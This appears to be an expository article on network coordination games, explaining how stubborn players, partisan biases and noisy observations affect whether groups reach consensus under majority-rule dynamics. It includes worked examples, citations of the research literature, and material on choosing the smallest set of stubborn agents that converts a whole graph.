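# How stubborn agents and noisy signals affect consensus in network coordination games

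## What is a network coordination game, and what counts as stubbornness and noise?

A network coordination game is a game-theory model of a group of people who each do better by making the same choice as others, but who each interact with only some of the group. The players are the points of a graph, and two players are neighbours if a line, called a link or an edge, joins them. Each player picks one of a few options, usually one of two colours, and may change the pick as play goes on. Uses of such games include modelling the emergence of social norms and conventions and the adoption of new technologies (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*). *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs* (Jones and Winkeler, 2026) gives other examples: friends settling on a restaurant, a pack of animals choosing a direction of travel,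 and a jury reaching a verdict.

The group reaches consensus when every player has chosen the same colour. Any colour will do, so this would be trivial for someone who could see the whole graph and give orders. It is difficult for the players because each one sees only the neighbours' colours and has to act without knowing how the choice affects the wider network.

Agreement can also be harder to reach when some players refuse to switch or when some of what players see is false. Researchers usually call these "stubbornness" and "noise", but they use each word for several different things, and a result about one kind of either often fails for another kind.

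### What the players earn

Most of the theory uses a pairwise payoff. Each player plays the same small game with every neighbour, worth one point if the two colours match and nothing if they differ, and the player's total is the sum over all links, as in McAlister (2026), in *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*. Write xᵢ for the colour of player i and N(i) for the set of i's neighbours. The payoff is then a count of matching neighbours:

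uᵢ = number of players j in N(i) with xⱼ = xᵢ

A player with three red neighbours and two blue ones earns 3 by choosing red and 2 by choosing blue. Red is therefore the best response, meaning the choice that has the highest payoff given what the others are choosing now. Because each choice earns one point per neighbour who made it, best response here is the majority rule, under which a player chooses what most neighbours choose. The player needs no information about the rest of the graph and does not forecast anything. Theorists call this kind of best response "myopic", and in many of their models one player at a time gets the chance to revise.

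If a player's four neighbours are split two against two, both colours are best responses. The usual convention is to keep the current colour. The majority rule does not guarantee consensus, because play can stop in gridlock, a state without consensus in which no player gains by switching alone. Gridlock often results from cohesive groups, whose members have enough links to one another that best response never leads them to copy outsiders.

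Experiments with people mostly use a unanimity payoff instead. Everyone earns a fixed sum if the whole group agrees before a deadline, and otherwise no one does. In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, 2010), for instance, the sum was two dollars and the deadline three minutes. According to *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (Hajaj, Yu and colleagues, 2018), the earlier experiments on networked consensus had in common a bonus for global agreement and a view limited to one's neighbours.

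With this change of payoff, the majority rule is not strictly the best response in most of the experiments. Suppose that 20 of 36 players are red and 16 are blue. No player can bring about consensus alone, so red and blue both earn nothing and either choice is a best response. A player has a definite reason to switch only when the other 35 all have the other color. The majority rule is still a sensible guess about where the group will end up, based on the only evidence the player has, but comparing human players with majority-rule players does not strictly compare them with players who choose the best response.

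A variant of the unanimity payoff gives players opposed interests. In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009), one player might earn $1.25 if the group agreed on blue and $0.75 if it agreed on red, while another might earn $0.50 for blue and $1.50 for red. Without unanimity, nobody earned anything. Kearns and colleagues describe this as a networked version of the "Battle of the Sexes", a classic game in which two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different entertainment. Each player would rather agree on the less profitable color than not agree at all. A player who holds out for the other color may persuade the group, but time may also run out before everyone agrees.

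### Stubborn agents, partisan players and inertia

A stubborn agent keeps one choice whatever the others do. Theorists usually derive this from payoffs. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) defines a stubborn agent as a player with a dominant strategy, a choice that remains best whatever the neighbours choose. *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents* (2019) gives an equivalent definition, a player whose best response never varies with the actions of others. A modeller can also fix the player's choice directly, which looks the same to the neighbours.

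A partisan player earns more from consensus on one option than on the other, but may still give way. The players with unequal dollar payments above are partisan. In the pairwise game the nearest counterpart is a bonus for choosing one colour. Return to the player with five neighbours, and add b points for choosing blue:

- red earns r
- blue earns 5 − r + b

With no bonus, three red neighbours are enough to make the player switch to red. With a bonus of 2, it takes four. With a bonus of 6, even five red neighbours are not enough, so the player is a stubborn agent. Arditti and colleagues treat the general case, in which an outside influence changes the share of neighbours that must choose the other action before a player switches. If the change is extreme enough, the player never switches.

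In the pairwise game, then, partisan players and stubborn agents differ only in degree. This is not true under the unanimity payoff, where a player who earns anything from the less-liked colour does best to concede once everyone else has agreed on it, however lopsided the payments are. Only a payment of zero or less for that colour would remove the incentive to concede.

A bonus of 2 for blue has the same effect as two extra neighbours who always choose blue. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-choice games on networks. For any set of unequal preferences, adding stubborn neighbours in the right places produces an equivalent game in which every player who wants to coordinate follows the plain majority rule. The equivalent game has the same equilibria and, from the same starting point and order of moves, the same sequence of choices. Results about stubborn agents are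 therefore relevant to partisan players too, at least where the payoff is pairwise.

A player can show inertia without preferring either colour. In the narrow sense, inertia means that a player whose neighbours split evenly keeps their last choice. McAlister and Fefferman (2024), in *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation*, liken it to a very small penalty for switching, so that a player switches for any real gain but not for a tie. More loosely, inertia covers any slowness to switch, such as revising rarely or reacting late.

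Suppose all three sorts of player start on blue with five neighbours each, and the neighbours turn red one by one. The player with inertia switches when three neighbours are red, perhaps after a delay. The partisan player with a bonus of 2 switches at four, and the stubborn agent never switches. If play stops when only three neighbours are red, all three players may still be on blue, and an observer would then be unable to tell them apart.

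Experimenters also use "stubbornness" as a score for behaviour. Judd and colleagues measured the proportion of time a subject held a colour while more of the subject's neighbours held some other colour. Kearns and colleagues measured the time a subject spent on the preferred colour while it was the minority colour in the neighbourhood. Any subject can score above zero without being a stubborn agent. A high score might come from a preference, slow reactions, or a deliberate attempt to signal to others. In the experiments by Hajaj and colleagues, some players earned money only if agreement failed. These players are adversaries, who differ from stubborn agents because they have no particular reason to stay on one colour.

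### Edge noise, choice noise and noisy private signals

Edge noise is random error on a link that makes a player see a neighbour's choice wrongly. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* (Jones and Christakis, 2024) describes a version with two colours. If the link from player V to player U is noisy, V sees blue when U has chosen red, and red when U has chosen blue. The noise is directional, so V may see U's choice wrongly while U sees V's correctly. One such error can change a player's choice. For example, if a player has three red neighbours and two blue ones but sees one of the red ones as blue, the player counts two red and three blue and, following the majority rule, switches to blue.

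Under choice noise the player sees the neighbours correctly and makes the error in choosing. McAlister and Fefferman describe older models in which players make best responses but, rarely, one of them changes strategy spontaneously. A more graded version is log-linear learning, where costly mistakes are exponentially less likely than cheap ones:

probability of red = e^(β·u(red)) / (e^(β·u(red)) + e^(β·u(blue)))

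Here u(red) and u(blue) are the pairwise payoffs of the two colours, and β sets how reliably the player picks the better one. When β is 1, a player with three red neighbours and two blue ones wrongly picks blue about 27 per cent of the time. This falls to about 5 per cent with four red neighbours and about 0.7 per cent with five. As β grows without limit, the errors disappear and the player always chooses a best response.

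Edge noise and choice noise can both leave a player on a colour that most neighbours do not hold, but they differ in what the neighbours see. When U slips and chooses blue, all of U's neighbours see blue. When a single link misreports U, only one neighbour is misled, so two players can hold different beliefs about U at the same time. Edge noise also leaves the real choices unchanged, so a group can be in full consensus while some of its members still see dissent, and those members may then break the consensus by responding to it. Cao and colleagues also study players who observe each neighbour only some of the time. This missing information is different from noise because what the players do observe is true.

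"Noisy signals" has a third meaning, common in work on voting and juries, where one option is correct and each person has a private, imperfect clue about which. In one such laboratory study, *News We Like to Share*, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) examined how sharing possibly biased news on social networks affects how votes pool information. A group in this setting can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In a network coordination game, neither colour is correct, and the useful information is what the other players are doing. Findings on how well voters pool their clues therefore do not establish how well players coordinate.

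Edge noise itself comes in two notations, which are easy to confuse. Under the flip version, a report shows the wrong colour with probability q. *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions* (2020) takes this form, as do Jones and Christakis. Under the substitution version, used in *Phase transition of the 3-majority opinion dynamics with noisy interactions* (2021), a random colour replaces the report with probability p. With two colours the random replacement is the true colour half the time, so the report is wrong with probability p/2. Equating the two gives

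q = p/2, or p = 2q

If p = 0.2, random colours replace about 20 of every 100 reports. About 10 of these replacements happen to be right and 10 are wrong, which is the same as flipping with q = 0.1. At p = 1 every report is a coin toss, which corresponds to q = 0.5. With more than two colours, the replacement is wrong more often, and the error probability for k colours is p(k − 1)/k. All three works use p for their noise level, but p = 0.1 in the 2021 paper means half as many false reports as p = 0.1 in the other two.

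### What researchers measure

The simplest outcome measure is the share of groups that reach consensus by the deadline, which Hajaj and colleagues call the consensus rate. It depends on which players are counted and when. Full consensus is impossible if two stubborn agents hold opposite colours, so researchers studying such players may check only whether the players who are free to switch have agreed. Hajaj and colleagues likewise leave their adversaries out of the count. The experiments by Jones and Christakis ended as soon as all players had the same colour, so even an agreement that would have lasted only one second counted as consensus. In a model where errors never stop, players can leave consensus as well as reach it, so a theorist may instead measure how much time the group spends at or near agreement.

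Researchers also record which option wins. The colours are interchangeable in the plain game, so the winner is of little interest there. It matters a good deal once some players are partisan or stubborn, because a minority might speed up agreement and also decide which colour the group agrees on.

The remaining outcome is the time taken, but an average over only the groups that finish can mislead. Suppose ten groups without noise all finish, in 60 seconds on average. Of ten groups with noise, four finish in 40 seconds on average and six run out of time. The noisy groups look faster by average finishing time. Statisticians therefore compare hazards, which take the unfinished groups into account.

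The hazard ratio is one set of groups' chance of reaching consensus in the next moment divided by another set's, counting only groups that have not yet reached it. If 2 in 100 such groups with noise reach consensus in the next second, compared with 4 in 100 without noise, the hazard ratio for noise is 0.5.

A published ratio describes the effect of a one-unit rise in whatever the researchers varied. If they record noise as a fraction between 0 and 1, one unit is the change from no false reports to only false reports, which is far larger than any change an experiment is likely to test. In the standard model, the ratio for a rise of 0.1 is the published ratio raised to the power 0.1, which is much closer to 1.

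## When does plain best response reach consensus, and where does it get stuck?

The usual benchmark for measuring the effects of stubbornness and noise is a group with neither. Its players see their neighbours' colours correctly, earn the pairwise payoff, follow the majority rule and keep their current colour at a tie. If they move one at a time, they always eventually stop changing colour. Whether they reach consensus depends on the graph and often on the starting colours.

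### Why play stops when players move one at a time

A link is "disagreeing" if the players at its two ends have different colours. When a player switches from a colour shared by s neighbours to one shared by a larger number t, its disagreeing links fall from t to s. No other link changes, so the total number of disagreeing links falls by t − s, which is at least 1. Since the total cannot go below zero, a graph with L links allows at most L switches, whatever order the players move in. From a random start with two colours, about half the links disagree, so the limit is about L/2.

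The player's own gain is also t − s, so each switch raises the number of agreeing links by exactly what the switching player gains. Game theorists call a game with such a total a potential game, a class that Monderer and Shapley defined in 1996. Each best-response switch increases the total, and gridlock occurs when no single player's switch can increase it further, even though it is below its maximum.

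The argument needs links that work in both directions. With one-way links, three players can cycle forever: player 1 copies only player 3, player 2 copies only player 1, and player 3 copies only player 2. If they start from red, blue, blue and move repeatedly in the order 2, 1, 3, the colours run RBB, RRB, BRB, BRR, BBR, RBR and back to RBB. Each of the six switches is a strict improvement for the player who makes it. In *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019) showed that with two colours and one-way links, some order of moves always leads to a stable colouring within 2n switches for n players, though other orders may never reach one. With more colours, and players who differ in which ones they may use, a stable colouring may not exist.

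### What happens when everyone moves at once

Two linked players, one red and one blue, will swap colours for ever if they always move at the same time. Each switches to match the other, although either switch alone would have ended the disagreement. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, describes the same swapping on an endless line of players in alternating colours. It also happens in a complete graph, where everyone is linked to everyone, if equal numbers start with each colour. With two red and two blue players, each sees one neighbour of their own colour and two of the other, so all four switch.

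With two colours, such swaps are the only possible cycles. Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, cite a theorem of Goles and Olivos that simultaneous majority updating on any finite graph ends in either a fixed colouring or a cycle of two colourings. According to *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017), Poljak and Sura proved this independently.

A variant of the link count explains why. Let xᵢ(t) be player i's colour in round t, and define

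F(t) = number of ordered pairs of neighbours (i, j) with xᵢ(t + 1) = xⱼ(t)

F(t) is the total number of matches between each player's colour in round t + 1 and their neighbours' colours in round t. F(t − 1) is the same total one round earlier. Because links are two-way, F(t − 1) is also the number of matches between each player's colour in round t − 1 and their neighbours' colours in round t. Each player's colour in round t + 1 is a best response to those same neighbours' colours, so F(t) cannot be smaller than F(t − 1). F never falls and cannot exceed twice the number of links, so it eventually stops rising. From then on, each player's next colour matches only as many of their neighbours' present colours as the player's previous colour would. Unless there is a tie, the next and previous colours must be the same, so the whole colouring repeats every two rounds or sooner. The argument also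 covers players who keep their colour at a tie, if each player counts as half a neighbour of themselves.

McAlister and Fefferman never saw a longer cycle in millions of simulated runs, and they conjectured that none exists when no player is ever tied. The argument above proves their conjecture for any number of colours.

Players who all move at once can therefore fail to reach consensus even on a graph without gridlock. One of McAlister and Fefferman's examples is the star, a central player linked to several others who have no other links. If the centre starts red and the rest start blue, simultaneous players keep swapping colours forever, but players who move in turn always reach agreement. In the experiments, people can usually switch whenever they like, so the one-at-a-time model seems closer to what they do.

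### Cohesive groups and the two triangles

Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a proportion p of their neighbours inside the group. With two equally good colours, a mixed colouring is stable exactly when the red players and the blue players each form a ½-cohesive group. Morris uses an infinite population for convenience, but this condition follows directly from the definition of best response, so it also applies to finite graphs.

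The smallest clear case has six players in two triangles, with a single link between one player of the first triangle and one of the second:

- players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another
- players 4, 5 and 6 are all linked to one another
- player 3 is linked to player 4

No stable colouring has a mixed triangle, because the odd one out has two neighbours of the other colour in the triangle and at most one neighbour outside it, and so switches. Each triangle must then be all red or all blue, which leaves four colourings, all of them stable. In two of them the triangles match and the group has consensus. In the other two, one triangle is red and the other blue. This disagreement persists because each triangle is ⅔-cohesive. Players 3 and 4 each have two neighbours of their own colour and one of the other, so neither switches.

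Whether the group gets stuck depends on the starting colours and on who moves first. Suppose every player starts with a random colour and, at each step, a randomly chosen player can revise theirs. Without the connecting link, each triangle would settle on its own initial majority, and the two would match half the time. The link raises the probability of consensus to 21/32, or about 66 per cent. It makes a difference when player 3 or player 4 has one red and one blue neighbour in their own triangle, because the player across the link then breaks the tie.

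With pairwise payoffs, gridlock earns the group only slightly less than consensus. In *Coordination Games on Graphs*, Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015) point out that the players' total earnings are twice the number of agreeing links, so the group earns 14 points when all seven links agree and 12 in gridlock. They also study joint moves, in which a set of players switches together and every one of them must gain. The gridlocked triangles survive these moves too. Players 1, 2, 5 and 6 already match all their neighbours, so they cannot gain from any move, and players 3 and 4 would each lose if they switched together.

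A ring of six players in the order RRRBBB is stuck only because of the convention that tied players keep their colour. The two players at each border between the colours are tied, since each has one red and one blue neighbour, and each block of three is exactly ½-cohesive. If tied players tossed a coin instead, the borders would move at random until one colour disappeared. With players revising one at a time in random order, this takes nine changes of colour on average, and red and blue are equally likely to win. Coin tosses would not change the outcome in the two triangles, because nobody there is tied.

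Larger networks have both kinds of gridlock. On an endless square grid, players on one side of a straight border can stay red while those on the other side stay blue. Each player next to the border has three of their four neighbours on their own side, so nobody is tied. A red rectangle in a blue grid is less stable. Each corner player has two red neighbours and two blue ones, so the rectangle lasts only as long as tied players don't switch. Morris shows that no finite group on this grid is more than ½-cohesive. He also proves that, with two equally good options, a stable mixed colouring always exists if the number of players within n steps of any player grows more slowly than exponentially in n. Growth tends to be this slow when players' neighbours are mostly neighbours of one another.

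### Counting the gridlocked colourings

Jones and Winkeler measure how prone a graph is to gridlock. They call a colouring locally optimal if each player's colour is more common among their neighbours than any other colour. A strict gridlock is a locally optimal colouring with at least two colours. This definition excludes stalemates that depend on ties, so the two triangles have two strict gridlocks and the six-player ring has none.

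A complete graph has no gridlock of any kind, because a player whose colour has the fewest holders wants to switch. If m players hold that colour, each of them sees m − 1 neighbours of their own colour and at least m of some other colour.

For other graphs, the count begins with players who have few neighbours. A player with one neighbour must share that neighbour's colour. A player with two neighbours can have a strict favourite only if both neighbours agree, so all three have the same colour. Inserting a new player in the middle of a link therefore forces the players at its two ends to match. Jones and Winkeler use this device to handle a player v with three neighbours a, b and c, who needs to match at least two of them:

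LO(G) = LO(G_ab) + LO(G_ac) + LO(G_bc) − 2 × LO(G_abc)

LO(G) is the number of locally optimal colourings of the graph G. G_ab is the same graph with an extra player on the links from v to a and from v to b, and the graphs in the other terms are defined similarly. Each of the first three terms counts the colourings in which v matches a particular pair of neighbours. Colourings in which v matches all three neighbours are counted three times, so the last term subtracts two of those counts.

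In the two-triangle graph with two colours, let v be player 3. Player 3 matches players 1 and 2 in all four locally optimal colourings, but matches players 1 and 4, players 2 and 4, or all three neighbours together only in the two consensus colourings. The formula gives 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 4. Subtracting the two consensus colourings leaves two strict gridlocks, as before.

If every player has at most three neighbours, repeating the step at each player breaks the graph into pieces that are easy to count. Jones and Winkeler extend the method to any number of neighbours, but the number of terms grows exponentially, and they think a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

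They also compare two graphs of 25 players, each made of five tightly knit groups of five. In every group, one player has links only inside the group, while the other four each have four links inside and four outside. Both graphs have four links between any two groups, so standard community-detection methods can hardly distinguish them. In one graph, each player with outside links has one link to each of the other four groups, and there are 20 strict gridlocks with two colours. In the other, each player with outside links has two links to each of two other groups, and there are no strict gridlocks.

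This contrast depends on how players treat ties. If every group of five has a single colour, an outward-looking player in either graph matches at least four of its eight neighbours, so it never strictly prefers to switch. If players keep their colour when tied, as is usual, all 30 such colourings without consensus are gridlocks in both graphs. The placement of the outside links matters when players sometimes switch at a tie.

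A strict count also misses some states from which play can never reach consensus, however ties are broken. Suppose a player sits between a red triangle and a blue triangle, with one link to each. The player in the middle can keep changing colour, but the triangles will never agree. Jones and Winkeler acknowledge such cases and leave them for later work, because finding them requires following the whole process of play.

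### How often do random networks get stuck?

Play may be unlikely to end in a gridlock even when one exists. McAlister and Fefferman studied both whether gridlocks exist and how likely play is to end in one, counting a stalemate at a tie as an equilibrium. They first listed every connected graph with up to seven players and checked which ones had a stable colouring other than consensus. The share with no such colouring, where gridlock is impossible, fell from 4 of 6 graphs with four players to 13 of 21 with five, 48 of 112 with six and 319 of 853 with seven.

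Simulations of larger groups used simultaneous best response on random graphs, in which every pair of players has the same independent chance of a link. One set used 10,000 graphs with 500 random starts on each. Groups reached consensus more often when players had more neighbours on average, and this average predicted the outcome better than the share of possible links that were present. A second set had about 619,000 runs, each on a new connected graph. Over 99 per cent ended in a stable colouring, and 3,330 ended up alternating between two colourings. The stable colourings without consensus came mainly from graphs with barely enough links to be connected, which McAlister calls "minimally connected" in his dissertation slides, *On Structured Models of Coordinating Systems*. The threshold for connection in a random graph of n players is about ln n neighbours per player, or 4.6 for 100 players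 and 6 for 400.

Proofs about very large random graphs support the link with the number of neighbours. In *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* (2019), Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai proved that a random start almost always leads to unanimity within four rounds if the average number of neighbours is at least a large multiple of √n. Goel and Sah extended this to graphs with far fewer links, requiring only an average of at least n^ε neighbours for some fixed ε above zero. The number of rounds needed is then of order 1/ε. For an average of about n^¼ neighbours, their bound is ten rounds.

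They explain the speed with a rough calculation. With n players, a random start usually puts one colour ahead by on the order of √n players. If each player has d neighbours, one round of majority updating multiplies that lead by roughly √d. With a million players and 100 neighbours each, a lead of about 1,000 grows to 10,000 after one round and 100,000 after two, and the minority soon disappears.

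Agents with few neighbours may not reach consensus. In *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs*, Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014) proved that large random graphs in which everyone has exactly four neighbours almost never reach unanimity. These graphs are connected, so connectedness does not guarantee consensus. McAlister and Fefferman's threshold probably reflects the number of neighbours, which also determines whether their kind of random graph is connected. Goel and Sah describe the case where the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than any power of n as still open.

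Gridlock can exist even on networks that usually reach consensus quickly. In *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs*, Minzer, Sah and Sawhney (2023) proved, with computer assistance, that a random graph in which each pair of players has an even chance of a link can almost always be split into two equal halves so that every player has more neighbours in their own half than in the other. The margin is about 0.176√n, which for 10,000 players is roughly 18 neighbours out of 5,000. If one half starts red and the other blue, nobody will switch. But the same graphs almost always reach unanimity from a random start, so play on dense random graphs hardly ever ends in these gridlocks. McAlister and Fefferman later conjectured that the same is true of a whole range of random graphs.

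These theorems are less useful for predicting experiments, because they concern very large graphs without community structure. Laboratory groups have a few dozen players at most, and experimenters often build in tightly knit factions. The example of the two triangles is probably a better guide to how those groups behave.

### What is "rational" when only unanimity pays?

The results so far assume the pairwise payoff. Under the unanimity payoff, where a player has a reason to switch only if all the others already agree, far more colourings are stable. The two-triangle graph has 64 colourings with two colours. Two are consensus, and 12 have a single dissenter, who would gain by switching. In the other 50, at least two players hold each colour, so no player can bring about unanimity alone and everyone is making a best response. These 50 are therefore stable, compared with only two colourings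 without consensus under the pairwise payoff. The links don't affect their stability, because under the unanimity payoff the graph affects only what players see, not what they earn.

Best response to the present colours therefore gives a player in such an experiment almost no guidance on how to act. A player who thinks ahead would choose whichever colour makes it more likely that everyone agrees before the deadline. That choice depends on guesses about people the player cannot see and on how the neighbours will react. Majority rule is only a heuristic for making it, and can be a bad one.

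In the gridlocked triangles, for example, players 1, 2, 5 and 6 see only their own colour and may well believe that the group has already agreed. Only players 3 and 4 know otherwise. Under majority rule, they keep their colours, and if everyone does so until the deadline, nobody gets paid. Suppose instead that player 3 switches from red to blue. Player 3 loses a point in pairwise terms, and the number of disagreeing links rises from one to two. Players 1 and 2 now each have one red and one blue neighbour. If either of them tries blue, the other has two blue neighbours and follows, and the group is unanimous.

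Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *The dual problems of coordination and anti-coordination on random bipartite graphs*, make the general point that players sometimes have to increase conflicts with their neighbours now so that the group can succeed later. Players can also do this by random error. Under the unanimity payoff, they lose no earnings by doing so, because nobody earns anything from matching neighbours before the whole group agrees. A subject who goes against the local majority in these experiments therefore departs from the best-response benchmark but has not necessarily made a mistake.

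## What do players who never switch do to best-response dynamics?

Stubborn agents on opposite colours rule out full consensus, but the players who are free to switch may still all settle on one colour. If every stubborn agent holds red, the only possible consensus is on red. These agents can then bring about, delay or prevent agreement, depending on the graph, the starting colours and how the free players respond to their neighbours.

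Arditti and colleagues classify pairwise games by the colours their stubborn agents hold. A game without stubborn agents is "regular", and consensus on either colour is stable. A game whose stubborn agents all hold the same colour is "biased" and has only one stable consensus. A game with stubborn agents of both colours is "frustrated" and has no stable consensus, but it always has at least one stable mixed colouring. If links work in both directions and players move one at a time, they eventually stop switching in all three cases, for the same reason as in a group without stubborn agents.

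### How many stubborn agents does it take?

Suppose 20 players are all linked to one another and all hold blue, and an experimenter then fixes some of them on red. With nine stubborn reds, a free player sees nine red neighbours and ten blue ones and stays on blue, so the group never reaches consensus. The same is true with one to eight stubborn reds. With ten, a free player sees ten red neighbours and nine blue ones, so the first to revise switches to red. This increases red's lead for the other free players, who then switch too, and the whole group ends up on red.

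Far fewer stubborn players are enough if the group has not yet settled. If the same 20 players start with 8 on red and 12 on blue, blue normally wins. Fixing three of the blue players on red puts red ahead by 11 to 9, and red wins instead.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Agreement*, found a similar effect of timing in the naming game, where pairs of agents negotiate a shared name rather than make best responses. In simulated complete graphs of 1,000 and 10,000 agents, about five stubborn agents present from the start could decide which name won. Once the group had agreed, overturning the agreement required about 10.8 per cent of all agents to be stubborn. With fewer, the expected time to overturn it grows exponentially with the size of the group.

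On other graphs the position of a stubborn agent matters as well as the number. Take the two linked triangles in gridlock, with players 1, 2 and 3 on red, players 4, 5 and 6 on blue, and a link between players 3 and 4. One stubborn agent in the blue triangle can end the gridlock, but only in the right place:

- If player 5 is stubborn on red, player 4 has two red neighbours (3 and 5) and one blue one, and switches. Player 6 then has two red neighbours and switches too, so everyone is red.
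- If player 4 is stubborn on red, players 5 and 6 each have one red neighbour and one blue one. Both are tied, so they keep blue and the group never agrees.

Fixing player 5 on red works better than fixing player 4, the only player in the blue triangle with a link to the red one. Player 4 already has a red neighbour across that link and needs only one more to switch. Fixing player 5 supplies that neighbour, and players 4 and 5 together then cause player 6 to switch. If player 4 is fixed instead, the red neighbour across the link has no effect, because player 4 no longer needs persuading.

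These examples assume the pairwise payoff. If players instead earn a payoff only when everyone chooses the same colour, a player who knows that someone will always choose red has a reason to choose red at once, since consensus on blue is impossible. A player who sees only their neighbours' colours may not know that a stubborn agent exists.

### The smallest set that carries everyone along

Como, Durand and Fagnani (2021), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, study the general problem of finding the smallest set of stubborn players that leads the whole group to red. Everyone starts on blue, an outsider forces the chosen set onto red, and the rest make best responses one at a time. Adding more stubborn reds to a set that works never stops it from working, because an extra red neighbour can only make red more attractive.

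A set works unless some cohesive group among the free players can hold out on blue, and that depends on what players do at a tie. Como and colleagues let a tied player switch, so a group holds out only if every member has more than half their neighbours inside it. If tied players keep their colour, exactly half is enough to hold out, and the outsider may have to fix many more players:

| Graph, with everyone starting on blue | Smallest set if tied players may switch | Smallest set if tied players keep their colour |
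|---|---|---|
| Complete graph of 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring of 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Two linked triangles | 2 | 3 |
| Square grid, 10 by 10 | 9 | at least 25 |

On the ring, a single stubborn red can turn every player red if tied players sometimes switch. If they never do, two adjacent free players who aren't red can stay that way for ever, so alternate players must be stubborn reds. On the 10-by-10 grid, when ties can break towards red, a full diagonal of ten stubborn reds is enough, but the smallest set is nine. Eight on a diagonal of the inner 8-by-8 square turn that square red. A ninth on the border then spreads red along its side and round the corners, because a corner player has only two neighbours and is tied as soon as one of them is red. When ties cannot break towards red, any two-by-two square of free players can avoid turning red. The grid divides into 25 such squares, and each needs at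 least one stubborn red.

In the complete graph, the smallest set is about half the players, whichever rule applies. Como and colleagues expect it to be a fixed share of the players in other very well-connected graphs too, and their simulations support this. In loosely connected graphs such as grids and trees, with ties allowed to break, its share can shrink toward zero as the graph grows. Dense graphs are therefore harder to convert once they have settled, although they usually reach consensus easily from a random start.

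Checking whether a proposed set works is quick. The check fixes the set on red, switches any willing player to red, and repeats the switching until nobody else is willing. With n players and s of them fixed, this takes at most (n − s)(n − s + 1)/2 best-response calculations, or 55 for 20 players with ten fixed. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. Como and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of other hard problems.

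Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a majority game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in any of three ways. In the game, each variable becomes a linked pair of players, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause becomes a player with four neighbours: the three players who stand for the ways to satisfy it, and one player whom all the clause players share. Extra players, each with a single link, balance the counts.

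A clause player needs two red neighbours out of four before red is a best response. The outsider fixes the common player and one player from each variable's pair, which sets an assignment. The clause players then all turn red only if the assignment satisfies every clause, in which case the remaining players follow. Finding a set of this size that turns every player red is therefore the same as solving the puzzle.

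Adding stubborn agents one at a time, always choosing the one who converts the most others, may work poorly under best-response dynamics. This method works well for problems with diminishing returns, where an extra agent never adds more than it would have added earlier, but best response does not have this property. In the complete graph of 20, the first nine stubborn agents convert no one and the tenth converts ten people, so the method gives no basis for choosing the first nine.

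Como and colleagues propose a random search that begins with every player fixed on red. At each step it picks a player at random and checks whether red would be a best response for that player, given who is still red. If so, the search releases the player if they are still fixed, or occasionally puts them back if they have been released. Putting players back is necessary because releasing them can lead to a dead end. On a ring of four, the search may be left with players 1 and 3, neither of whom it can release, even though player 1 alone would be enough. If the chance of putting a player back is small, the search in the long run spends most of its time at the smallest sets that work.

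In simulations on random graphs of up to 70 players, the search matched the optimum on graphs small enough to check every possibility. Fixing the same number of best-connected players instead turned only about 30 per cent of the larger graphs red. A player's number of connections is therefore a poor guide to who should be stubborn, at least under majority rule on graphs of this kind.

### Can consensus survive individual biases?

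Partisan players change these numbers because they need more or fewer red neighbours before they switch. Como and colleagues solved this case exactly for the complete graph. Let F(z) be the share of players who are willing to choose red when a proportion z of their neighbours, or less, is red. The smallest number of players to fix is

M = n × (the largest value of z − F(z)), rounded up

or zero if z − F(z) is never positive. The best players to fix are the most reluctant ones. Suppose that ten of 20 players switch to red once a quarter of their neighbours are red, and the other ten wait for three quarters. The formula gives M = 5. With five reluctant players fixed, each eager player sees 5 red neighbours out of 19, just over a quarter, and switches. The remaining reluctant players then see 15 out of 19, which is more than three quarters, and follow. If the outsider fixes five eager players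 instead, the other five eager players switch but red stops at ten. The reluctant players see only 10 red neighbours out of 19 and stay on blue.

Although the players in this group are neutral on average, five stubborn agents have the same effect as ten in a group where every player is neutral. The eager players switch first, and once enough players have switched, the reluctant ones do too.

Arditti and colleagues give a test for whether a group will reach consensus whatever biases its members have within a known range. They consider every possible split of the players into a red camp and a blue camp, and give each player the strongest bias the range allows towards their current colour. If at least one player in every split would still gain by switching, the group reaches consensus from any start with probability 1. If there is a split in which no player would gain by switching, some fixed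 set of biases within the range keeps the group divided for ever.

The guarantee also covers biases that keep changing during play. The proof shows that from any colouring, some sequence of at most n switches leads to consensus, and that each switch is an improvement under every bias in the range. Players who revise in random order will eventually follow such a sequence. That may take a very long time, so the theorem does not guarantee that a group would agree before an experiment's deadline.

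The complete graph of 20 passes the test if every player's bias is worth less than one matching neighbour. It fails if the bias is worth exactly one, because the players can get stuck in an even split, with ten who prefer red playing red and ten who prefer blue playing blue. Each player then has nine neighbours of their own colour, plus a bias worth one more, against ten of the other colour, so switching gains nothing and nobody switches. If only one player is biased, the same graph passes with any bias below 19, so a small bias in everyone can prevent consensus when a much larger bias in one player would not.

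Passing the test does not always mean that consensus lasts. Arditti and colleagues give an example with seven players, some of them joined by one-way links, in which only player 1 has a bias. Player 2 sees only player 1, and each later player has at least two of their three links to players earlier in the order, so the whole group tends to follow player 1. Player 1 also has three links:

- If the bias always stays below 3 in either direction, the group settles permanently on one colour.
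- If it is always above 3 towards red, player 1 is stubborn and the group always ends on red.
- If it can swing beyond 3 in both directions, an outsider who controls it can make the group move back and forth between red and blue consensus for ever.

### When opinions can meet in the middle

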